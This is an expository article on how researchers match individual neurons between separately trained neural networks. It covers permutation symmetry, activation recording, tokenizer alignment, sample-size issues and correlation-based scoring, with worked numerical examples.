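# Statistical methods for matching individual neurons between independently trained networks

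## What it means for two networks to have the same neuron

Neuron matching is the task of finding which neurons in one artificial neural network correspond to which neurons in another. Researchers use it to learn whether two networks trained separately on the same problem are similar internally as well as in their outputs. They have applied it to image classifiers since at least 2015 and to language models more recently. People also match neurons before merging two trained models into one. The usual result is the matching fraction, which is the percentage of neurons in one network, the reference network, that have an acceptable partner in the other.

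### Neurons, activations and seeds

A neural network is a calculation in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes the new list on. A neuron, or unit, is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number that appears there for a particular input. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the activation of neuron $j$ as

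$$\sigma(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j).$$

The neuron multiplies each incoming number in $\mathbf{x}$ by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant $b_j$ (the bias) and applies a fixed function $\sigma$, the activation function, to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The next stage of the network multiplies the result, the neuron's activation, by further weights, called the neuron's outgoing weights. Training adjusts all these weights and biases until the network does its task well.

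Each channel of a convolutional layer in an image network computes the same weighted sum at every position of the image, producing a grid of activations. By convention, the whole channel counts as one neuron. The first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 96 channels, each with a 55 by 55 grid. Language models are far larger. For example, the medium-sized version of GPT-2, released in 2019, has 98,304 neurons.

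Some neurons respond to things a person can name. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in image networks that fire for curved edges at a particular orientation. Gurnee and colleagues found a GPT-2 neuron that fires almost exactly when the preceding token (a word or piece of a word) contains a comma.

Training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order, and a number called the seed fixes these random draws. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) assembled language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Accuracy hardly depended on the seed, and only two of the fifty runs stood out as abnormal. Models with different seeds agreed less on individual answers. On multiple-choice science questions, their agreement settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

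Near-equal performance between networks also prompted *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), on which much of the later work builds. The study trained four AlexNets from different random starting points on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The networks classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly. They could have scored this closely whether they had learned the same features or solved the problem in different ways.

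### Why neuron 17 is not neuron 17

Comparing neurons by position, first with first and second with second, fails because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Suppose a network has two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons, and one linear output. Neuron 1 has incoming weights (2, −1), bias 0 and outgoing weight 3. Neuron 2 has incoming weights (1, 1), bias −1 and outgoing weight −2. For the input (2, 1), the activations are 2·2 − 1·1 = 3 and 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the output is 3·3 + (−2)·2 = 5. Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights and biases, leaves the output unchanged for every input.

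If we swap the two neurons, moving each one's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight together, the activations become 2 and 3, in that order, and the output is still (−2)·2 + 3·3 = 5. If we swap only the incoming weights and biases, the output becomes 3·2 + (−2)·3 = 0, so the network no longer computes the same function.

The result holds for every input, because the output is a sum and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. For a layer of $N$ neurons with outgoing weights $\mathbf{a}_j$, and any reordering $\pi$, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general statement:

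$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{a}_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\pi(j)} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_{\pi(j)}) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{a}_j\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j).$$

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. This property is called permutation symmetry. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) credit the observation to Hecht-Nielsen (1990) and count the equivalent orderings. A plain network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3498, and ResNet50, a common image classifier, has about 10^55109. Training arrives at one of these orderings, and only the seed determines which. Neuron 17 of one network therefore has no particular correspondence to neuron 17 of another, even if both networks contain exactly the same set of neurons.

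ReLU networks have a second freedom. Double neuron 1's incoming weights to (4, −2) and its activation rises from 3 to 6; halve its outgoing weight to 1.5 and the output is still 5. The size of an activation is thus partly arbitrary too, and Li and colleagues chose a measure of similarity that ignores scale. (GPT-2's activation function is a smoothed relative of the ReLU, for which the trade is only approximate.)

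A network's neurons generally can't be replaced with arbitrary mixtures of them without changing what the network computes. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons before or after it gives the same result, but rotating them generally doesn't. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its individual coordinates are special directions and features have some incentive to line up with them. Without that incentive, there would be little reason to look for matching neurons. Even with it, features often fail to line up with individual neurons.

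### Responding alike to the same inputs

Here, two neurons count as the same if their activations rise and fall together when both networks process the same images or text. Gurnee and colleagues call such neurons "universal", and this is the narrowest of several kinds of similarity they distinguish. Two networks may give the same outputs, use the same algorithm or hold the same information without having any neurons in common.

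Other work counts two neurons as the same if they have the same weights, or if they have the same effect on the network's output. *Model Merging* (2026) presents weight matching as the alternative to activation matching that needs no data. Weight matching is awkward beyond the first layer, because a deeper neuron's incoming weights follow the order of the neurons in the previous layer, and that order varies with the random seed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on the output by setting chosen neurons to zero and recording how much the model's predictions changed.

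Two neurons can have statistically similar responses without being the same neuron. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur texture detector and a dog body detector, which would often fire together on ordinary photographs even though they are different features.

### From a score matrix to a percentage

Once both networks have run on the same inputs, each neuron in the first can be given a similarity score with each neuron in the second. These scores form the score matrix, which has a row for each neuron in the first network and a column for each neuron in the second. The matrix is 96 by 96 for the first layers of two AlexNets and has more than nine billion entries for two medium GPT-2 models. The usual score is the correlation between the two neurons' activations, which is 1 when they have a perfect positive linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation.

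A made-up matrix for two networks of three neurons shows how little of the final percentage the matrix settles by itself.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The same set of scores can give a matching fraction of 100% or 33%, depending on the criterion. If each neuron in network A is matched to its highest-scoring partner in network B and the score must exceed 0.5, all three pass, with A1 and A3 sharing B2. If partners can't be shared, A3 is matched to B3 at 0.30, and two of three pass. Matching from B to A, with sharing allowed, also gives two of three, because B3 has no partner above 0.5. If the threshold for matching from A to B rises to 0.7, only A1 passes. The result is the same if a score must exceed chance by 0.5 and the best score expected by chance is 0.2 in each row.

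Six choices, then, stand between two trained networks and a published fraction.

1. The inputs. Li and colleagues used the ImageNet validation photographs, Gurnee and colleagues 100 million tokens of text. A neuron that fires only on computer code will show no clear partner on text that contains none.
2. The score. Correlation is the standard, but Li and colleagues also tried mutual information, which picks up relations that are not straight lines.
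3. The pairing rule, which says whether partners may serve more than once and whether the preference has to run both ways. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match.
4. The baseline, an estimate of how high the best score would be without any real correspondence. It matters because the best of many thousand candidates will look fairly good by luck. Gurnee and colleagues compare each neuron's best score with the best it reaches against random mixtures of the other network's neurons.
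5. The threshold. Gurnee and colleagues use 0.5 and say outright that no principled value exists.
6. The neurons that count. A fraction may describe one layer or a whole network, and it may ask for a partner in one other network or in several.

Published fractions of matching neurons range from about 1% for GPT-2 medium to over 80% for AlexNet's first layer. This spread is evidence of a difference between language and vision only if the studies made the same six choices.

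### Why anyone wants the number

One reason to match neurons is to test whether separately trained networks learn largely the same ones, as the comparison of four AlexNets asked. If they do, the task and the data determine what a network learns, and random initialisation matters little. Li and colleagues called this convergent learning, and later writers call it the universality hypothesis. Olah and colleagues claimed that analogous features and circuits (small groups of connected features) form across models and tasks, but acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal. The fraction of neurons that match makes this claim measurable, at least for single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues compared models with the same architecture and training set but different seeds, because a change of seed is presumably the smallest change one can make. The similarity across seeds then gives a rough ceiling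 for networks that differ in more than the seed.

Much interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained networks by studying one network in detail. How useful that work is for understanding other networks depends on whether they learn the same features. Olah and colleagues imagine that, if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could consult a "periodic table of visual features" for each new model. If universality mostly fails, little of what researchers learn from one network would carry over to others, and Gurnee and colleagues think effort would then be better spent on automated methods that can start afresh on each network.

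The other reason is practical, since most neurons in a large model are hard to interpret and nobody can inspect a hundred thousand of them by hand. A neuron that reappears across networks is less likely to be an accident of one training run, so recurrence can serve as a filter. Gurnee and colleagues started with this hunch and found that the neurons that passed their test usually did have a clear interpretation. Dravid and colleagues have since applied the approach to models of up to 30 billion parameters, and they point out that it requires no list of concepts to look for and no extra training.

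Model merging uses the matched pairs of neurons, not the percentage that match. Ainsworth and colleagues reorder one network's neurons to resemble the other's as closely as possible so that they can average the weights, which requires giving every neuron a partner even when the match is poor.

### What superposition leads one to expect

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show a unit in an image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic, and a leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network that represented five features in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of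 the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement creates some interference between features, but it causes little error because rare features seldom occur together.

Two networks could represent the same features and still have hardly any neurons that match well, because features can be combined into neurons in many ways. Suppose a neuron in one network adds up features 1 and 2, and a neuron in the other adds up features 1 and 3. If the features are independent and equally strong, the two neurons correlate at 0.5. If each neuron mixes three features and they share one, the correlation is 0.33.

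*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) trained pairs of toy networks on 64 features. Each network had 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and the two in a pair differed only in their initialisation. Even when both networks stored the same features, they arranged them differently, and almost every neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in the other network was below 0.5.

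Some neurons should still match. Dravid and colleagues argue that the features most useful to a network each get a neuron mostly to themselves, and that these neurons recur across networks, while neurons that mix several features differ from one network to the next. If so, a minority of neurons should match well, and they should be easier to interpret than the rest. Some evidence from biology supports this idea. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) assumes that two systems will pack their features differently, but lists as a limitation that certain visual cells, such as those selective for faces, have strikingly similar tuning across individuals and species.

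A low matching fraction is consistent with superposition but does not establish it, because polysemantic neurons also appear in models with spare capacity. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that nobody has yet measured how much superposition and other causes each contribute in a trained model.

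## Recording activations that can be compared

To compare two networks, researchers run both on the same inputs and record a list of each neuron's activations, with one entry per sample. In a language model a sample is a token, and in a convolutional layer it is one position in one image. Entry 5,000 must refer to the same piece of text or the same patch of image in every list from both networks, or the scores computed from the lists are meaningless.

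### Choosing the inputs

Li and colleagues used the ImageNet validation set, which holds 50,000 photographs that were not in the training data. The language-model studies all used text from the Pile, a large public mixture of web pages, books, research papers and code. Gurnee and colleagues used about 100 million tokens, Dravid and colleagues about 10 million, and Nandan and colleagues 5 million, taken from a version without the copyrighted parts. Nandan and colleagues list their small sample as a limitation.

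The mix of text matters as well as the amount. Dravid and colleagues count about 46% of the Pile's tokens as formal and scientific text, 34% as general prose, 12% as code, 4% as conversation and 3% as mathematics. A sample of 10 million tokens therefore contains only about 320,000 tokens of mathematics, and a neuron that responds only to mathematics must be matched using those. This matters more for larger models, because their matched neurons fire increasingly on code and mathematics.

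The inputs need not resemble the training data. Gurnee and colleagues studied GPT-2 models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, but recorded activations on the Pile, which includes patents and biomedical abstracts that were rare in training. A correlation describes how two neurons behave on the chosen mixture of inputs, so if they agree on news articles but disagree on code, their correlation will depend on how much code the sample contains.

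Some tokens are better left out. Gurnee and colleagues cut their text into stretches of 512 tokens and excluded padding, newlines and the special token that opens each stretch. They give no reason, but a possible reason for excluding the opening token is that many neurons in GPT-2 medium respond strongly to it, which can make otherwise unrelated neurons look correlated. Suppose two neurons fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, and both jump by 10 on the opening token, which is one token in 512. The jump adds about 0.195 to each neuron's variance, and the fluctuations add 0.09. The correlation is then 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.09) = 0.68, even though the neurons are independent on every other token.

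A diffusion model, which generates images from noise, has activations only while it is generating, so one cannot simply show it a photograph. To match neurons in diffusion models with neurons in models that analyse images, Dravid and colleagues had the diffusion model generate 50,000 images, spread evenly over the ImageNet categories, and recorded its activations as it did so. They then passed the finished images to the other model.

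### Before or after the activation function

A neuron has two values that can be recorded: the weighted sum before the activation function (the pre-activation) and the value after it.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, before | −8 | −2 | −6 | −4 | 2 | 4 |
| Neuron B, before | −2 | −8 | −4 | −6 | 2 | 4 |
| Both neurons, after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The correlation is 0.63 before the ReLU and 1 after it. Later layers receive only the values after the ReLU, which are identical for the two neurons, so the disagreement on the first four inputs does not affect the rest of the network's computation.

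Gurnee and colleagues found that their universal neurons, the ones most likely to match, usually have a strongly negative pre-activation and only occasionally a large positive one. Correlating pre-activations would therefore give much of the weight to inputs on which these neurons are nearly inactive. GPT-2's activation function still lets small negative values through on such inputs, down to about −0.17.

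The main matching studies use the values after the activation function. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, compared this choice with using pre-activations. They matched the neurons of two image classifiers, trained a curve of intermediate networks joining the two, and measured accuracy along the curve. Accuracy was highest when they matched on values after the activation function, lower with pre-activations, and lowest with no matching. This test measures how well a matching helps to connect two networks, so it is only indirect evidence about which recording gives the most correct matches.

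### Positions in an image

Li and colleagues treated every position in a convolutional channel's grid as a sample, so one photograph yields 3,025 samples in AlexNet's first layer. The fully connected layers near the output have no grid, so each photograph yields only one sample there.

| AlexNet layer | Units | Positions per image | Samples from 50,000 images | Pairs of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
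| conv1 | 96 | 3,025 | 151 million | 9,216 |
| conv2 | 256 | 729 | 36 million | 65,536 |
| conv3 and conv4 (each) | 384 | 169 | 8.5 million | 147,456 |
| conv5 | 256 | 169 | 8.5 million | 65,536 |
| fc6 and fc7 (each) | 4,096 | 1 | 50,000 | 16.8 million |

The fully connected layers have the most pairs to score and the fewest samples to score them with, so an unrelated pair is much more likely to score high by chance in fc6 than in conv1.

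Counting positions separately also makes the comparison stricter. Two channels that both detect wheels but respond at different places in the image may agree poorly position by position, even though they would agree if each grid were averaged to a single number per image.

### Two models that divide their input differently

Networks that differ only in their seed split text into the same tokens, so their lists of activations line up automatically. Models from different families usually have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Gurnee and colleagues identified this mismatch as an obstacle to comparing families.

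When two models use different tokenizers, Dravid and colleagues align their activations using the text's underlying bytes, since each token covers a run of consecutive bytes. Dravid and colleagues keep only the token boundaries that both tokenizers share, and average each neuron's activations over the tokens between one shared boundary and the next.

Suppose two models read the text "neurons fire", which is 12 bytes long. Model A splits it into "neur", "ons" and " fire", with boundaries after bytes 4, 7 and 12. Model B splits it into "ne", "urons", " fi" and "re", with boundaries after bytes 2, 7, 10 and 12. Both models have boundaries after bytes 7 and 12, so there are two aligned positions, "neurons" and " fire". If a neuron in A has activations 2, 4 and 1 on its tokens, averaging within each aligned position gives 3 and 1. If a neuron in B has activations 1, 3, 0 and 2, averaging gives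 2 and 1.

A neuron in A with an activation of 0 on "neur" and 4 on "ons" averages 2 over the whole word, the same as a neuron with an activation of 2 on both pieces. Averaging therefore loses the most information about neurons that respond to fragments of words, so a cross-family comparison may understate how many of them match.

Vision Transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each as a token, need a similar step. An image 224 pixels wide gives a 14 by 14 grid with 16-pixel patches and a 16 by 16 grid with 14-pixel patches. Dravid and colleagues drop the tokens that don't correspond to a place in the image, then use bilinear interpolation to stretch the smaller grid to the size of the larger. Each new cell is an average of the four nearest old cells, weighted toward the closer ones. For example, a new cell midway between old cells holding 0, 4, 0 and 8 gets 3. Stretching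 the 14 by 14 grid to 16 by 16 increases the number of positions from 196 to 256 but adds no information.

### How many samples there really are

Activations at neighbouring positions are similar. In AlexNet's first layer, each filter covers a patch 11 pixels wide and moves 4 pixels at a time, so horizontally adjacent patches share 7 of their 11 columns of pixels. In text, a neuron that responds to medical writing stays active through most of a medical abstract, so the abstract's second hundred tokens add little evidence about whether the neuron has a match in the other network.

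Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise estimate. If the activations of two unrelated neurons resemble their own previous values with correlations $a$ and $b$, and the resemblance fades geometrically with distance, a standard approximation from time-series analysis is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - ab}{1 + ab}.$$

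With $a = b = 0.9$, 10 million tokens are equivalent to about 1.05 million independent samples. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0$, they are equivalent to the full 10 million, because precision drops only when both neurons are persistent. Precision therefore suffers most for pairs of neurons that track topic or genre. In the extreme case, where both neurons stay on or off for a whole stretch of 512 tokens, 10 million tokens are equivalent to about 19,500 independent samples, and 5 million to fewer than 10,000.

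Dependence between samples from the same document or image makes the estimated correlation less certain but does not shift it much. Short passages from many documents give more independent evidence than long passages from a few. One can estimate the uncertainty by recomputing the scores on random resamples of whole documents or images, which keeps dependent samples together. Gurnee et al. and Nandan et al. report token counts but do not adjust for dependence.

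### Neurons that rarely or never fire

Raw token counts are also misleading for neurons that are almost always silent. A neuron that fires on one token in a million will fire about 100 times in the 100 million tokens sampled by Gurnee and colleagues, but only about 10 times in 10 million tokens and 5 times in 5 million. Its correlation with any other neuron depends almost entirely on those few firings.

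Suppose two neurons fire equally often, always at the same strength, and coincide on half of their firings. Their true correlation is then very nearly 0.5. With 100 firings, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.05. With 5 firings, the standard error is about 0.22, and the only possible estimates near the true value are 0.4 and 0.6. If the threshold is 0.5, the pair has about an even chance of counting as a match. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons fire less often than others in the same layer, so the neurons that determine the matching fraction tend to be the ones that need more data.

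A dead neuron, one that gives the same output on every sample, has an undefined correlation because the formula divides by its standard deviation, which is zero. Software may return an error value that spreads through later steps, or a score of zero if the programmer has added a small constant to the denominator. How a study counts dead neurons changes the matching fraction it reports. If 100 of 1,000 neurons are dead and 45 of the others match, the fraction is 4.5% of all neurons or 5% of live ones. Either is defensible if the study states which it uses. Gurnee and colleagues divide by all 98,304 neurons and give no rule for dead ones.

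Nearly dead neurons cause more trouble than dead ones because their scores look valid. Two ReLU neurons that each fire once, on the same token, have a correlation of 1. Requiring a minimum number of firings, set before scoring, removes such pairs. For GPT-2, the rule has to count positive activations rather than nonzero ones, because the model's activation function rarely outputs exactly zero and a silent neuron's output still varies slightly.

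### When more data stops changing the answer

Much of this theory can be avoided by increasing the sample until the matches stop changing. Tatro and colleagues found the same alignment for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, whether they used 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 images. This test is lenient because they compared units only within a layer, where there are few candidates, and because each image supplies activations at many positions.

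Dravid and colleagues ran the check on larger models. For the language models Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, they varied the sample from a thousand to 100 million tokens and compared the matched set at each size with the set from the size before. The overlap kept rising with more tokens, and they chose 10 million as a compromise between stability and the amount of computation. They ran the same check on a diffusion model and OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an image model trained on captioned pictures, using between 1 and 50,000 images. For these models, the number of matches levelled off and the overlap approached 1.

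The vision figure is better supported than the language figure, which was checked on one pair of models. The main language results extend to models of about 30 billion parameters, where more of the matched neurons respond to code and mathematics. Those neurons fire on a small part of the sample, so 10 million tokens may be less adequate for the largest models than for the pair tested.

They also tested whether generated images distort the result. Since a diffusion model can't process real photographs in the same way, they used two image-analysis models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, and matched their neurons once on real images and once on generated ones. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated images produced about 93% as many matches as the real ones. Of all the matches found with either set, roughly 80% were found with both.

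These two figures imply that for every 100 matches found on real images, generated images yield 93, about 86 of which are among the original 100. The number of matches can therefore be fairly stable even when the set of matched neurons is less so, which matters for studying individual neurons.

### Same layer or every layer

Li and colleagues compared each unit only with units in the same layer of the other network. Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron with every neuron in every layer, and Dravid and colleagues did the same for models whose layers don't correspond one to one.

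The wider search let Gurnee and colleagues test the assumption behind same-layer comparison, that matching neurons lie at the same depth. For each layer of one GPT-2 medium model, they counted which layers of the other models contained its neurons' best matches. The matches were concentrated at similar depths, so they suggested that studies of larger models could compare only adjacent layers. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, so a full comparison of two models covers 576 pairs of layers. Comparing each layer with its counterpart and the counterpart's immediate neighbours reduces this to 70 pairs, about an eighth of the total, and comparing only counterparts reduces it to 24.

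If each neuron takes its highest-scoring partner as its match, restricting the search to nearby layers can only lower its score or leave it unchanged, so the raw fraction of neurons above a fixed threshold cannot rise. Under a mutual nearest neighbour rule, that fraction may increase, because a neuron whose best match in a distant layer was not mutual can form a mutual pair in a nearby layer once the distant layer is excluded. Searching fewer candidates also lowers the best score expected by chance, so the baseline needs the same restriction.

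The evidence that matched neurons sit at similar depths comes from networks with identical architecture. Across families, Dravid and colleagues found matched neurons at many depths, with no pattern common to all model sizes, although some models, such as Pythia-6.9B, had more of them in early layers. They counted where matches occur within one model, so their results don't show whether the two neurons in a pair sit at the same relative depth. Until someone measures that, searching all layers is safer for models with different architectures.

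### Correlations without stored activations

Storing the activations of two GPT-2 medium models on 100 million tokens would take 2 × 98,304 × 100 million numbers. At 4 bytes each, that is about 79 terabytes. (Gurnee and colleagues give 36 petabytes, which appears to be a slip.) Fortunately the correlation, which the next section defines, depends on the data only through a few sums:

$$r = \frac{\sum xy - n\bar{x}\bar{y}}{\sqrt{\sum x^2 - n\bar{x}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum y^2 - n\bar{y}^2}},$$

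where $x$ and $y$ are the two neurons' activations, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ their means, and $n$ the number of samples. One can process a batch of text, add its contribution to each sum and discard the activations.

Suppose a neuron in A has activations 0 and 2 on the first batch, and a neuron in B has activations 1 and 3. On the second batch, the neuron in A has activations 4 and 0, and the neuron in B has activations 5 and 0.

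| | $n$ | $\sum x$ | $\sum y$ | $\sum x^2$ | $\sum y^2$ | $\sum xy$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Batch 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 25 | 20 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 35 | 26 |

The means are 1.5 and 2.25. The numerator is 26 − 4 × 1.5 × 2.25 = 12.5 and the denominator is √11 × √14.75 = 12.74, so the correlation is 0.98, the same as it would be from the full lists.

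For whole networks, the sum of products needs one entry per pair of neurons, while the other sums need only one per neuron. Each network's activations on a batch form a table with a row per token and a column per neuron, and a single matrix multiplication of the two tables gives the batch's contribution to the sum of products for every pair.

That matrix takes up most of the memory. For two GPT-2 medium models, its 9.7 billion entries occupy about 39 GB in 32-bit numbers. Comparing one reference network with four others takes about 155 GB if all four matrices are held in memory at once. The number of tokens affects the running time but not the size of the matrix. Each token requires 9.7 billion multiplications per pair of models, so 100 million tokens require nearly 10^18.

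A 32-bit floating-point sum stops growing at about 16.8 million when 1s are added to it one at a time. Long runs should therefore sum each batch before adding it to the total, or keep the totals in 64-bit numbers, which takes twice the memory.

The largest models in the study by Dravid and colleagues have around 2 million neurons each. A full matrix of scores for two such models would have about 4 trillion entries and occupy about 16 terabytes. Mutual nearest neighbours depend only on the best score in each row and each column, so the whole matrix does not have to be in memory at once. One can compute the scores for one pair of layers, update the record of best partners, and reuse the memory for the next pair, though this requires running the inputs again or storing some activations. On eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, Dravid and colleagues needed about half an hour to match two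 models of roughly 100 million parameters and about 24 hours for two of roughly 30 billion.

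## Scoring how alike two neurons are

A score reduces two neurons' lists of activations to one number. Li et al., Gurnee et al., Nandan et al. and Dravid et al. all use the Pearson correlation as the score for their main results.

### The Pearson correlation

To compute it, subtract each neuron's mean $\mu$ from its activations, divide by its standard deviation $\sigma$, multiply the two resulting lists entry by entry, and average the products:

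$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{x_t - \mu_x}{\sigma_x}\cdot\frac{y_t - \mu_y}{\sigma_y}.$$

A sample raises the correlation if both neurons' activations are above their means or both are below, and lowers it if one is above and the other below. The correlation lies between −1 and 1. The running-sum formula in the previous section gives the same value.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
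| Neuron A (mean 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Neuron B (mean 2) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| A minus its mean | −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| B minus its mean | −1 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Product | 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The products add up to 12, of which token 4 contributes 9. The squared deviations add up to 12 for A and 14 for B, so the correlation is 12 / √(12 × 14) = 0.93.

If we multiply B's activations by 10 and add 3, they become 13, 3, 23, 53 and 23, and the correlation is still 0.93. Correlation ignores scale and offset, which suits neurons because their scale is partly arbitrary and the next layer's biases can absorb a constant. Scale varies a lot in practice. Li and colleagues found that the mean activations of units within one AlexNet layer differed by a factor of ten to a hundred, and that the mean for the most active conv2 unit ranged from 49 to 120 across their four networks.

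A score that depends on scale would make many similar neurons look different. Tatro and colleagues ran their curve test with one such score, the Euclidean distance between activation lists, and got lower accuracy than with correlation.

The correlation depends heavily on the neurons' largest activations. Suppose two neurons both fire at strength 10 on the same 1% of tokens. On the other 99%, their activity is weak, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and unrelated. The shared firings add 0.99 to each neuron's variance and the weak activity adds about 0.25, so the correlation is 0.99 / 1.24 = 0.80.

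This weighting is usually desirable because strong firings have the most effect on later layers. It matters most for universal neurons, whose large activations are rare, so their scores depend on a small share of the tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that the pre-activations of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve.

A high correlation can also hide differences in how two neurons respond to rare inputs. Suppose two neurons fire equally strongly on the same 1% of tokens, and each also fires on a further 0.05% where the other doesn't. Their correlation is 0.95, yet each responds to a feature that the other doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons inside single models, and suggest as one explanation that the duplicates may respond to the same common feature but differ on rarer ones.

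### What a correlation of 0.5 means

A simple model gives the number a meaning. Suppose each neuron's activation is the sum of a component $z$ that both neurons share, such as one feature of the text, and a private component, such as a mixture of other features:

$$x = z + e_A, \qquad y = z + e_B.$$

Let the three components be independent, let each private component have variance $v$, and let the shared one have variance $sv$, so that it is $s$ times as strong. Independent components have zero covariance, so the covariance of $x$ and $y$ is just the variance of $z$, which is $sv$. Each neuron's total variance is $sv + v$. Dividing one by the other gives

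$$r = \frac{sv}{sv + v} = \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

| Strength of shared part, $s$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A correlation of 0.5 means that half of each neuron's variance is shared, as in the earlier example of two neurons with one of their two features in common. But a linear prediction of B's activation from A's explains only a quarter of B's variance (the squared correlation), because A's private component adds noise to the prediction and B's private component can't be predicted from A.

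If the shared component is $s_A$ times as strong as the private part in one neuron and $s_B$ times in the other, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + 1/s_A)(1 + 1/s_B)}},$$

which Dravid and colleagues derive for the neurons most dedicated to a given feature in two networks. It is the geometric mean of the two shared fractions. If a feature makes up 90% of the variance of its neuron in one network and 20% in the other, the correlation is √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.42. A low score can therefore come from a neuron that is almost pure in one network and has only a muddled partner in the other.

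The value 0.5 is also a boundary in this model, because only one feature can supply more than half of a neuron's variance. Each feature that does so therefore has a neuron of its own. Dravid and colleagues use this to justify counting strongly matched neurons as if they were features. The 0.5 in the work on GPT-2 doesn't directly have this meaning, because Gurnee and colleagues apply it after subtracting a baseline.

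The formula requires the private components to be independent of each other. Dravid and colleagues argue that they nearly are, since two networks can combine their leftover features into neurons in very many ways. If the leftovers are random mixtures of 100 features and $s$ is 1, accidental overlap typically shifts the correlation by about 0.05 in either direction, and by more if there are fewer leftover features.

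Independence can also fail because of the data. The fur and dog detectors from the first section have a large shared component but no feature in common. The formula converts variance shared on the recorded inputs into a score, so a high score doesn't show that two neurons contain the same feature.

### Mutual information

The Pearson correlation measures only how close a relation is to a straight line. Suppose neuron A's activation is 0, 1 or 2, equally often, and neuron B's activation is 1 when A's is 1 and 0 otherwise. A's activation completely determines B's, but their correlation is exactly 0 because B's activation is 0 both when A's is 0 and when A's is 2.

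Mutual information detects relations of any shape. It compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the neurons were independent:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Mutual information is zero only when the neurons are independent, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. In the example, the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) each have probability 1/3, and B is silent with probability 2/3. The mutual information is therefore ⅓ ln 1.5 + ⅓ ln 3 + ⅓ ln 1.5 = 0.64 nats.

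A and B would hardly count as the same neuron, though, because B responds when A's activation is in the middle of its range, and a later layer could not use one in place of the other. High mutual information means that one activation predicts the other well, which is a weaker condition than the two neurons responding alike.

If two neurons' activations follow a joint normal distribution, their mutual information depends only on their correlation r. It equals −½ ln(1 − r²), which is 0.14 nats at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.83 nats at 0.9. Mutual information can rank potential partners differently from correlation only when the relation is curved or the activations are far from normal.

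Activations are continuous, so the probabilities in the formula must be estimated. Li and colleagues drew 60,000 random samples per pair and sorted them into histograms. They set the bin edges at percentiles so that each bin holds 5% of a neuron's activations, and added a bin for all activations up to 10⁻⁶ because ReLU units often output exactly zero. A unit that is inactive on 60% of samples has one bin for those samples and about eight for the rest, and no unit has more than 21 bins.

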